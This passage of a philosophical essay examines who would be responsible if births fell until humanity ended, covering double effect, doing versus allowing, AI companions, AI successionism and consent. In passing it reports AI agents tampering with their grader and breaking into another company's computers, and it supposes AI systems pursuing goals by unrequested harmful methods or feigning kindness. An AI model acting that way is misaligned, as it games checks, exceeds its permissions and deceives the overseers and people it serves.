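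Suppose that other developers release a substitute because they want fewer births. If the two products are identical, Carla is equally free with either. The motive affects only how much the developers are to blame, and perhaps not by much if the first group also foresaw what would happen. In Murray and Lombrozo's closest comparison, someone who wanted the death received a rating of 6.30, compared with 5.74 for someone who only foresaw it.

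In practice, the products would probably differ. Developers who wanted fewer births would have a reason to make the companion most absorbing for users in their late twenties and thirties, and to have it criticize every man Carla mentions. They would intend the criticism to discourage her whether or not the men were any good, which makes it manipulation even if the companion never lies to her. Developers who only wanted subscriptions might add the same features without considering births, but they would still be manipulating her.

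## Unintended effects and AI systems that act on their own

What developers do can differ from what they aim to do. If an AI companion leads many users to stay childless, developers who only wanted subscriptions will probably call this a side effect and say that nobody can end humanity by accident, but that defence confuses the two.

### Intended and foreseen harm

People intend a harm if it is their goal or a means to their goal. They merely foresee it if they expect it to follow from what they do but it is neither of these. According to the doctrine of double effect, intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm.

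The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Foot compared the doctrine of double effect with the doctrine of doing and allowing. A judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing and killing an innocent man. The driver of a runaway tram can avoid five people on one track only by steering into one person on another. Foot thought that the driver may steer away but that the judge may not kill the man. Double effect would explain this, because the judge needs the man to die, while the driver would still avoid the five if the person on the side track escaped. Foot preferred a different explanation. The judge would be killing one person to avoid allowing five deaths, but the driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch, who kills nobody by leaving it alone. Turning the tram still seems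 permissible, and Foot's explanation can't account for that.

So neither distinction replaces the other, and they combine in all four ways:

| | Wants births to fall | Only expects births to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Does it | An agent releases the sterilant to end humanity | A factory releases the same substance as waste because filters are expensive |
| Allows it | An AI system withholds fertility advice so that humans will die out | An AI system gives no advice because it is busy running a power grid |

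The factory's owners gain nothing from anyone's infertility, but they have still made people infertile, and doing harm doesn't become allowing harm just because the harm is unwanted.

The developers may also intend more than they admit. Suppose they notice that subscribers usually cancel when they find a partner, and they redesign the companion to keep users single. They then intend for users to stay single, as a means to profit, even if the missing children remain a side effect. One rough test of what they intend is whether they would mind if users kept subscribing but also married and had three children each.

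### The paralysis argument

The developers may not foresee the effect at all, since nobody has yet measured what AI companions do to births. It seems natural to reply that people do nothing wrong by causing what they couldn't have predicted. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, use unpredictable effects to attack the doctrine of doing and allowing itself. Their argument, which a journal published in 2021, goes roughly like this:

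1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to give somebody an equal benefit. Without this, the doctrine couldn't explain why we may not drive over one person to rescue five, since that act both kills and saves.
3. Providing a benefit is not, in the same way, better than allowing one. If you could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let them have it.
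4. Almost everything we do changes who is born. A trip to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilises the egg. The people who result will go on to harm some people and help others.
5. We have no more reason to expect these distant harms if we act than if we stay at home.
6. The distant effects matter far more in total than the ones we can foresee.

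It follows that we should do as little as possible. Suppose causing a death counts as −3, allowing a death as −1, and either saving a life or letting someone be saved as +1. If a shopping trip eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 others, its score is −300 + 100 = −200. If staying at home allows 100 deaths and allows 100 people to be saved, its score is −100 + 100 = 0. The shopper ought to stay at home, even though the numbers of deaths and rescues are the same either way.

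MacAskill and Mogensen regard this as absurd and conclude that people who accept the doctrine must give something up. The argument would also distort our judgments of the seven cases. Opening a bakery would count as doing grave harm to countless strangers, so the developers of the substitute could say they were no worse than bakers. The bystander's conduct would count as exemplary because it does nothing while births fall.

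Someone could reply that distant harms don't count as ours once they pass through other people's choices. Quinn suggested a limit of this kind for harms that are remote from what we do and more directly due to somebody else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms trader. A brutal dictator wants weapons to murder civilians and will buy them from a rival if the trader refuses. The trader should still refuse, and they think the obvious reason is that selling the weapons would make the trader an active party to the murders. They accept that it can sound wrong to say the trader killed anyone, but think this is only because such words usually suggest direct involvement.

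This shows that a harm can count as ours after passing through someone else's choice, though not that it always does. The arms trader knows what the customer will do, while the shopper knows only that somebody will eventually do something terrible because of a small delay in traffic. Quinn's limit could cover the shopper without covering the trader. But it would not help the developers much, because their users do nothing wrong by staying childless.

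MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept that we should devote our lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The purpose of such work is important enough to weigh against its unpredictable harms. This is extraordinarily demanding, as they admit, and would rule out the bakery as well as the companion.

### Whether an act raises anyone's risk

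*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) offers a less drastic reply, which also appeared in a 2023 article. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall, she endangers the drivers below. Now suppose she instead replaces a rock that was already there with an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and may hit a different car. If it kills somebody, Ann has caused that death, but she hasn't put any driver at greater risk than before.

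Unruh thinks that everyday actions are like replacing the rock. A trip to the supermarket may determine who dies in an accident 200 years from now, but for any particular person it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. If an act doesn't increase anyone's risk in advance, the reason against it is much weaker, and certainly too weak to require us all to stay at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen object to replies of this kind. They imagine a community that is thinking of buying an ambulance that can't brake for a pedestrian if more than one patient on board would die as a result. The ambulance would raise everyone's overall chance of survival, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh answers that we should look at each kind of harm separately. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, and their better chance of reaching hospital doesn't change that. The companion's developers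 might say that it leaves users better off on balance because it makes them less lonely. By Unruh's reasoning, if it also makes users who want children less likely to have any, that is a separate harm that the developers still need to justify.

Suppose the developers launch the companion in 2030 without knowing how it affects births. It is designed to fill the evenings of single adults, so although it might raise births, a fall is an obvious enough possibility that they ought to look into it. If they were selling a spreadsheet instead, they would have no more reason to expect fewer births than more, and the launch would be like replacing the rock.

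Suppose that by 2040 a good study has found that 60 out of every 100 users who wanted children had a child, compared with 80 out of 100 similar people who never used the companion. Each new user who wants children is then 20 percentage points more likely never to have any. The developers can no longer defend themselves with Unruh's reply, because they know that selling the companion raises these people's risk.

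The study doesn't make the launch wrong in hindsight. Unruh separates whether someone was allowed to act from who should compensate the people harmed. Knowing that people may later have claims to compensation can still be a reason to take precautions. Shoppers can't take useful ones because they don't know who will suffer or how. The developers, however, can release the companion in a few regions first and decide in advance what effect on births would make them withdraw it.

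But Unruh's test has a gap when the outcome is extinction. The test is whether an act increases somebody's risk of harm, and people who are never conceived face no risks. A product could end humanity and still pass, as long as all its users were content to be childless and somebody looked after the last generations. Someone with a further-loss view could ask instead whether an act makes extinction more likely. A shopping trip doesn't, as far as anyone can tell, but a product known to suppress births does. This change seems sensible, though it gives up Unruh's focus on what people do to particular victims.

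Even a small increase might then matter. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you are about to press a button that has a tiny chance of killing one person, and you learn that it could kill a million people instead. Even if the chance was low enough to ignore before, you would need to think again.

### Leaving the product on sale

Suppose the developers read the study in 2040 and change nothing. They might say that they acted in 2030 and are now only letting things run. Jason Hanna's case of the poisoner, which Unruh and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both discuss, tests this excuse. In the morning, someone puts poison in a teapot. Another person drinks from it every afternoon and will die unless warned. If the poisoner says nothing, he fails to stop the morning's act from becoming a killing, but he does not commit a second one.

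If the poisoner could either warn the victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems the poisoner should warn the victim. Normally we should save five people rather than one, so staying silent seems worse than merely allowing a death. Suppose instead that five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain path. Driving over that person seems wrong. Normally, someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one, so staying silent also seems less bad than killing.

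Ingmar Persson doubts that we can defend both reactions. He thinks special concern about our own wrongs, rather than everyone's, looks self-indulgent, and he can't see why what we do *now* should have special importance. Unruh's solution is to classify the poisoner's silence as an unusual case of allowing harm, made more serious by special obligations to people we have wronged or will wrong. This fits a deliberate poisoner well, but less clearly fits developers who couldn't have known better in 2030, since they may not have wronged their early users. However, Unruh also thinks the poisoner must warn the victim even if the poison got into the pot through carelessness, or because the pot was the only safe place to hide it from a murderer, so having created the danger may be enough to give someone a special obligation.

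How closely the developers resemble the poisoner depends on whether they still run their product. If they gave away a program that runs on users' own devices, they have finished acting, and the most they can do is warn people. If the companion runs on the company's computers, the developers are still providing it, charging for it and signing up new customers. In Foot's terms, they are sustaining a process that would otherwise stop. Each sale after the study is a new act by people who know the companion's likely effects, so "we left it running" is a misleading description.

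The fund that automatically makes the payment is more like the poisoned teapot. Directors who set it up and later decline to close it are letting their own earlier act end humanity. Directors who join a century later can say that somebody else set up the fund, although it was still the company's act.

The mountain path example also suggests a limit on how developers may remedy the harm. They can publish the study, redesign the companion or shut it down, but they may not secretly program it to manipulate users into having children, because that would be another wrong.

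### Many small contributions

One company's effect on births might be tiny. Suppose births are exactly at replacement level and 128 firms each release a product that permanently lowers them by 0.1%. One of these products alone would take nearly 700,000 years to end a population of eight billion. Together, they reduce each generation to

0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.88

times the size of the last, which is about what the United Nations' projected fertility for 2100 would do. Humanity would die out in a little over five thousand years.

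Each firm can truthfully say that the other 127 would have ended humanity without it. But if one firm withdrew its product, removing a contribution of only 0.1%, humanity would last about 42 years longer, and the total number of people in all later generations would rise by about half a billion, from 58.55 billion to 59.05 billion.

In a real market, this difference could disappear. If one firm closed its companion, its users might move to a rival's, just as the dictator would find another arms trader. Unruh holds that an act can count as harming either because it makes a difference to a harm or because it causally contributes to one. A firm whose customers would otherwise have gone to a rival still causally contributes to the harm, even though it makes no difference to it.

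Whoever encouraged the firms may be easier to hold responsible. Unruh tentatively suggests that policy makers who knowingly give companies incentives to emit greenhouse gases share responsibility for the harm the companies do. A government that subsidised all 128 firms would be in a similar position if it knew their combined effect. It could see the whole 12%, even though an individual firm might see only its own 0.1%. If nobody adds up the effects, nobody foresees the decline, and we can at most criticise people for failing to check.

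### When an AI system chooses the method

In all these cases, people chose the product. Suppose instead that officials ask an AI system to cut a country's energy use over the next century, and the system starts paying people to stay childless.

We first need to know whether the prohibition on doing harm applies to machines. Frances Kamm argued in 2020 that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the prohibition exists to protect victims, it should apply to machines and people alike, but if it depends on the agent's personal point of view, it may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

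A machine that only offers people money may have no victim. If it also has no point of view, neither of these two rationales makes it worse for the machine to end humanity than to let humanity end. We would have to appeal instead to the value of humanity itself, or to the conduct of the people behind the machine.

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, asks when people count as doing what their machine does. Quinn's train case suggests they do if they control the machine and intend its harmful movement. Woollard thinks these conditions are neither sufficient nor always necessary. Someone who could stop a rolling log but lets it hit an enemy has both control and intention, yet seems only to allow the injury. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when the car skids towards a pedestrian doesn't intend to hit anyone, but we would still say the driver hit the pedestrian, because we treat a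 car as an extension of its driver.

Nobody has quite this relationship to a driverless car. Woollard argues that our existing ideas may not settle who, if anyone, does what the car does, and that societies may need new conventions, such as counting the owner as doing it or treating the car as if it were an agent. But she thinks some constraint still applies. A driverless car taking a patient to hospital should stop for a pedestrian trapped in the road, even if the patient will die because of the delay.

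In the simplest case, an AI system follows instructions. If officials tell it to pay people to stay childless, they are making the same offer as the company, using a different tool. Foot observed that having someone killed isn't strictly killing them, but seems just the same morally.

The officials are harder to judge if the system generates the idea of the payment without being told to. They didn't order or expect it, but they could have foreseen that a system free to use any effective method might use a terrible one. Unruh describes someone who pours an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. That person still has a reason not to pour it in, even without knowing when the residue will form or exactly what the poison will do.

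Officials also have recent evidence that AI systems find methods nobody asked for. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Anyone who now gives a powerful system a broad goal and no limits takes a known kind of risk. This makes the officials reckless, but it doesn't mean they foresaw the end of humanity.

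Their position changes once they learn about the payments. If they then do nothing, they are like the poisoner, except that they can probably switch the system off. Sven Nyholm, whose work Woollard discusses, argues that if people can still adjust a machine's settings or turn it off, it acts under their supervision and we can hold them responsible.

The officials might reply that the system made its own decision. Another person's free and informed choice can sometimes relieve those who acted earlier of responsibility, but if the system isn't a responsible agent, its decision can't relieve the officials of responsibility for the offer in this way. The philosopher Christian List thinks that people could build morally responsible machines. If the system were one, it might share the blame, but on Blomberg's view its guilt wouldn't reduce the officials' guilt.

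A system might instead cut energy use by ending help it had been giving, such as arranging fertility treatment. We normally think a human doctor is entitled to stop helping by retiring. Woollard explains such permissions by saying that our bodies wouldn't really belong to us if we always had to use them for other people's benefit. A driverless car with no passengers doesn't have the same claim to its own body. Requiring it to prevent crashes needn't create extra work for its programmers either, because they have to program some response anyway.

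The same reasoning seems to apply to a system that arranges fertility treatment. It can't cite exhaustion or other plans for its life as reasons not to help. Its owner may object to the cost of running it, but Woollard thinks our permission to withhold our property is much weaker than our permission to withhold our bodies. So although a system that does nothing only allows births to fall, it has less excuse than a person would.

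### Decline that nobody plans

Births could also fall without any person or AI system choosing to lower them. As Lo and Zhao summarise it, *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how growing reliance on AI may slowly erode human influence. Human influence and births could each fall without the other. But a society that relied on AI systems to run its housing, schools and clinics might find it hard to raise births again if those systems began to serve families badly.

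Lo and Zhao's model shows how human numbers could fall without any AI system intending it. Some AI systems in the model spend part of their resources on helping people, so in normal times they reproduce more slowly than those that spend everything on copying themselves. But systems that share software and equipment can fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Natural selection can then favour some helpfulness, as long as people can tell which systems were helpful and the systems can't easily restore themselves.

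Even then, there may not be enough help to keep the human population from shrinking. If AI systems can grow without human support, humans may die out. If the systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and in the model this prevents them from driving human numbers to zero. These are theoretical results about population growth as a whole, and having fewer children is only one way a population can shrink.

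A shaper is hard to identify in this story, because natural selection isn't an agent and so can't do or allow harm in the relevant sense. But people do decide which systems to fund, deploy and restart. Someone who keeps paying for systems that they know are lowering births contributes to the decline, as each of the 128 firms does, while others may only allow it. Lo and Zhao point out that people have an incentive to let somebody else check which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone may share the benefits.

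Governments could restrict the systems that don't help people, but Lo and Zhao find that the good behaviour this produces may gradually disappear once the restrictions end. On McMahan's account, a government that lifted its own restrictions would be withdrawing protection that it had provided and had to keep enforcing, so it would be allowing the decline, even if it knew exactly what would follow.

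## What would make such an ending peaceful

An unplanned decline would involve no attack on anyone, and many people would call it peaceful. Supporters of artificial successors use similar words for deliberate endings. They usually mean that the last people would die naturally and in comfort. An ending could be peaceful in this sense even if neither those people nor anyone before them agreed that humanity should end.

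### What advocates propose

Shiller's proposal is still the most explicit. He wants humanity to make way for artificial creatures with better lives. He suggests letting births gradually stop, and also that people could have artificial children instead of human ones.

Besides ruling out force and suicide, he doesn't claim that anyone should stop people from having human children, and he says that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to individuals. The last humans would also have to live in relative comfort, because he argues that we should benefit future generations only when we would sacrifice comparatively little. He thinks they needn't be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny. He would also accept keeping a token number of people in small communities, in which case humanity wouldn't die out.

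Shiller doesn't say who would do the engineering or how they would get people to have fewer children. He writes about what we should do "as a species", which suggests a joint decision, but none of the seven cases involves one.

David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity died out, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction". In a dying-extinction, people live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He finds only this kind acceptable, and he wants it to come about because people decide not to have children. The sterilant would cause a dying-extinction that doesn't meet this condition, because everyone would die of old age but nobody would have chosen to be childless.

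AI successionists, who see AI as humanity's rightful heir, have recently talked mostly about who should inherit the world and said little about births. None of the following statements proposes lowering them. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, since AI trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Richard Sutton, a winner of computing's Turing Award, was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to an essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). *Would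 the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, has described an attitude that comes closer. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes him as saying that some people who work in AI consider having human babies unethical and don't want a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. This account is second-hand, and Lanier doesn't say that these people want to change anyone else's behaviour.

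Other writers expect fewer people without wanting humanity to end. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Handoff to Bots* (2025), takes falling births as given and hopes that robots and AI agents will keep the economy growing for the people who remain. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want artificial or enhanced beings to replace humanity from those who want the two to coexist. Torres predicts that coexistence wouldn't last, but people who hope for it haven't thereby endorsed extinction.

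*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the fullest description of a gentle ending, as a scenario rather than a proposal. AIs offer every human an adorable robotic child that learns from its parents and adopts their values. A global one-child policy gradually phases humans out, though Tegmark adds that the policy might be unnecessary if prosperity and entertainment reduced births enough. The last people feel that they belong to the most fortunate generation ever. Tegmark presents this feeling as compatible with a one-child policy, which would presumably have to be enforced against anyone who wanted a second child.

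### Four claims about a peaceful ending

Someone who calls an ending peaceful could be making any of four claims:

1. Nobody kills anyone.
2. Nobody forces anyone.
3. Everyone affected consents.
4. Nobody wrongs anyone.

Nobody kills anyone in any of the seven cases, but the other claims often fail. The last column below includes only complaints by people who exist at some point.

| Case | Does anyone lose the choice? | Do people agree to humanity's end? | Who could say the shaper wronged them? |
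|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilant | Yes, everyone | No | Everyone it makes infertile |
| Penalty | Yes, people who can't afford the tax | No | Those people, if the tax violates their rights |
| Payment | No | No | Anyone the company exploits or misleads |
| Withdrawal | Yes, people who can't have children without help | No | People with a claim to the support |
| Substitute | No | No | Users whom the product manipulates |
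| Argument, honest | No | Mostly, among those it convinces | Perhaps nobody |
| Argument, manipulative | Partly, through deception | No | Everyone it deceives |
| Bystander | No | No | Anyone it had a duty to help |

Even the claim about killing may not hold in practice. India's sterilisation campaign was meant only to reduce births, but the official inquiry recorded well over a thousand complaints of deaths. A shaper would also have to keep the last old people from dying early because nobody was left to feed them.

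An ending doesn't necessarily wrong somebody just because not everyone consented to it. A couple who don't want children need nobody's permission, however much their parents or neighbours mind. But a company that knowingly sets out to change the decisions of nearly everyone alive is trying to settle humanity's future for all of them, including those who turn its offer down, so it needs a stronger justification than the couple does.

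### Galtung's two kinds of violence

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research, argued in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969) that a society without fighting can still do people serious harm. He distinguished direct violence, which someone commits, from structural violence, which is harm built into social arrangements, such as a distribution of land or medicine that leaves some people to die young. Galtung called the absence of direct violence "negative peace" and the absence of structural violence "positive peace".

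His definition of violence is very wide. He wrote that violence is present when influences on people keep what they actually achieve, in body or mind, below what they could have achieved. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century wasn't violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but a death from it today is, because the medicine exists.

On this account the sterilant isn't even negatively peaceful, since whoever releases it injures people's bodies. The withdrawal looks like structural violence if a society could easily help people have the children they want but is organised so that it doesn't. Galtung also thought rewards could be a form of violence. A consumer society may narrow what people do with their lives by rewarding them for buying things, even if it doesn't punish those who don't. The payment and the substitute could therefore count as violent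 even if everybody enjoyed them.

Critics, including the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, have objected that such a wide definition lumps together wrongs that differ in kind and need different remedies. This objection seems right here. Police can arrest someone who spreads a sterilant, a parliament can pay for nurseries, and a regulator can make a company redesign its AI companion. Calling all three problems violence makes giving people an income for life sound like poisoning them, and it doesn't help anyone solve the problems.

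The definition also requires a view about what people could have achieved. If a woman is content without children, we can say that the payment kept her below her potential only if we assume that her potential included motherhood. Galtung's narrower point, that the absence of direct violence doesn't show that an arrangement is harmless, still holds. A shaper therefore can't answer people who wanted children and couldn't have them by pointing out that nobody was hurt.

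### Agreeing not to have a child

Someone who accepts the payment has agreed to stay childless, but she hasn't agreed to the end of humanity. She may have given no thought to whether humanity should continue, or she may very much want it to. Similarly, a man who sells his house to a mining company has agreed to move. If the company also buys every other house and digs up the village, he hasn't agreed to that, and he had no authority to agree to it for his neighbours.

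Everyone could accept the payment even if everyone wanted humanity to survive. Suppose each person values the income at 100,000 and would give up 300,000 to keep humanity going. Suppose also that one person's refusal lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Refusing is then worth

300,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.0003

to each person, and it costs 100,000. They all take the money. If humanity dies out as a result, each of them is 200,000 worse off by their own reckoning. The company couldn't claim that humanity had chosen to end, because everybody would have voted against it.

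These figures assume that people care a lot about a distant extinction. If most would give up only 1,000 to prevent it, the result is roughly what they wanted. The company can't tell which is true from how many people accept, since they would accept in both cases.

The honest argument differs from the other cases because anyone an AI system convinces that it is wrong for people to have children has accepted a view on which humanity ought to die out. Her private decision therefore agrees with her opinion about the species. Of the seven cases, this comes closest to an ending people consent to, although children too young to judge the argument and adults who reject it still haven't consented.

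### Whether a vote could supply the missing consent

A worldwide referendum on the company's scheme would at least let people vote on extinction itself. Those who wanted the income but not the extinction could vote no, and in the example above they all would. If the company expected to lose such a vote and went ahead anyway, it could hardly claim that humanity had chosen the result.

Suppose that 60% voted yes instead. The winners already had the right to stay childless, so the vote gives them only a claim to decide for the other 40%, about 3.2 billion people. Majorities also impose taxes and speed limits on people who voted against them, but those people keep most of what matters to them and can campaign to change the law later. A vote to end humanity would take away the future that the minority voted to keep, and eventually no one would be left to reverse the decision.

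People who aren't alive yet couldn't take part in the decision. Kulveit (2025) argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that current humans have no right to make this decision for all potential future humans, and that it would betray earlier generations who struggled to get us here. But if our ancestors' sacrifices gave them a say over whether we have children, every childless person would be wronging them, which is implausible. It is also doubtful that people who will never exist can have a right to decide anything. A slow decline, however, would include some thirty generations of people who *will* exist, and they have as good a claim to decide their own future as we have, so a single vote in 2030 can't settle the matter for them.

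Kulveit also says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would mainly happen through force or trickery. This seems to overlook that the payment could work without either, since people can hope that somebody's children will inherit the world without wanting any of their own. A better argument in the same essay is that humanity could become much wiser than it is now, and should do so before considering any handover. Humanity could still choose to end after becoming wiser, but it couldn't reverse its extinction.

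### People who still want children

Shiller's conditions may prevent the result he recommends. Like the people a superintelligence failed to convince, those who refuse could keep humanity going on their own. If they made up 5% of the population and had just enough children to replace themselves, there would still be 400 million people in a thousand years. The shaper would have to do something more about them to end humanity.

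Some writers expect that few people would refuse. The online essay *A gentle apocalypse* imagines AI friends and games so satisfying that having children seems no more urgent than a New Year's resolution to eat better. It allows that small factions might leave mainstream society and limit the AI they use. One reader replied that many people will still want children, and that robots able to change nappies might encourage more of them to become parents. Nobody knows which prediction is right, so someone who changes the incentives and promises not to force anyone has to be prepared for many people to keep having children.

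People in this minority can claim that nobody should stop them from having children, but they can't demand that other people have children so that theirs will have classmates. They also have a fair intermediate claim to land, medical care and schools, which may be expensive to provide for scattered families.

A gentle plan is hardest to carry out if 400 million people stay. Shiller wants humanity to make way partly because people need a lot of food and space that artificial creatures could use more efficiently, and those who stay would go on using them. Torres expects posthumans to see the remaining humans as an obstacle for the same reason. Keeping only a token number of people would satisfy Shiller's concern for diversity, but it wouldn't satisfy the 400 million unless nearly all of them agreed to have no descendants.

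### Disclosure and a way back

Suppose that the company advertises the payment honestly and says that it hopes humanity will end. Judging by the Supreme Court's ruling in the Field case, people may not need to know about that hope to make an informed decision about their own lives. But disclosure is necessary for consent to the end of humanity, because nobody can agree to that without knowing it is being proposed.

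Disclosure isn't enough, because a woman who knows the company's aim and dislikes it may still take the money, since her refusal would change almost nothing. Disclosure would probably help more by provoking opposition. Governments could ban the offer, and other companies could pay people to have children. If the company hides its aim to avoid this, it prevents people from contesting a decision that affects everyone.

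The shaper would also have to be honest about what comes afterwards, and it might not know. Tegmark points out that the charming robotic children might only be playing along until the last humans die, and that a superhuman system could easily exploit human affection. He compares guarantees about the successors' behaviour to a will that no human would be left to enforce. If people agreed to make way for kind and happy successors, their agreement wouldn't cover successors that turned out to be different.

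A way to reverse course would answer part of the objection about future generations, since each could decide for itself. Reversal would have to be practically possible as well as legal. Kelly says that no country whose birth rate fell below replacement has ever raised it back above, and that even payments of $75,000 per newborn have made no difference. The first claim is slightly overstated, because Sweden's fertility fell to about 1.6 children per woman in the early 1980s and briefly passed 2.1 around 1990. But lasting recoveries are rare enough that a shaper shouldn't count on one.

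In practice, it could also become too late to reverse the decline nearly three centuries before the last person died. Conservation biologists often use 500 breeding adults as a rough minimum for a population's long-term genetic health. At one birth per woman, a population of eight billion would fall below 500 after 24 generations, or about 720 years. Smaller groups have recovered, however, and stored embryos might help.

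A company could do much better than the automatic fund described earlier by publishing its aim, asking each generation to vote on whether to continue, and setting money aside for raising births again. If the last few hundred people then all agreed, under no pressure, to have no more children, almost everyone affected by that decision would have consented to it. But decisions that other people made centuries earlier would already have made starting again very difficult.

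### How advocates could reply

Advocates can say this standard is unfair. Defenders of paying people not to have children point out that somebody has shaped the conditions of every choice about children, and that nobody asks all of humanity to consent to child benefit. If influence alone made an ending unpeaceful, no ending or continuation of humanity could be peaceful.

The objection to changing the incentives to have children can't just be that it influences people. It has to rest on how strong the influence was, whether those responsible were honest about it, and whether the people affected could resist it. An employer who cancels part-time work affects a few hundred families, who can complain or find another job. Someone born in 2400 can't complain to the directors who launched the payment that changed the incentives, and she may find few other people her own age.

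Advocates also say that our successors would be our children in every way that matters. *A gentle apocalypse* argues that biological children replace us anyway and are no more a continuation of us than AI would be. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson compares AIs to descendants who leave Earth and settle in space. He thinks it makes no sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant before it exists. His comparison is a good reason to welcome artificial descendants alongside human ones, but a much weaker reason to have them instead, because settling in space doesn't require everyone on Earth to stop having children.

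The best reply is that a gentle ending, though perhaps not blameless, is far better than a violent one, and people may have to choose between them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man building AI at a large company who expects humanity to lose control permanently. He doesn't want this, but thinks it "still much better" than everyone dying, which is what he fears most. He was talking about power, not births, but an advocate of gentle extinction could reason the same way.

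Most people would consider the gentle ending far better because it murders nobody, but someone who cares only about the number of good lives may see little difference. Suppose humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 generations of eight billion people each, or 80 trillion people. A massacre tomorrow would prevent all of those lives, while a decline at one birth per woman would allow about eight billion of them, or 0.01%. How the last human generations are treated would matter enormously to them, but Tegmark similarly remarks that, over billions of years, this is the only difference between his gentle and violent scenarios.

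The comparison justifies a gentle ending only if the alternative is a violent one. If an AI system were about to kill everyone and could be talked into paying people to stay childless instead, whoever persuaded it would deserve our thanks. But the company behind the payment could have built a railway with the money, and people would have gone on having children.
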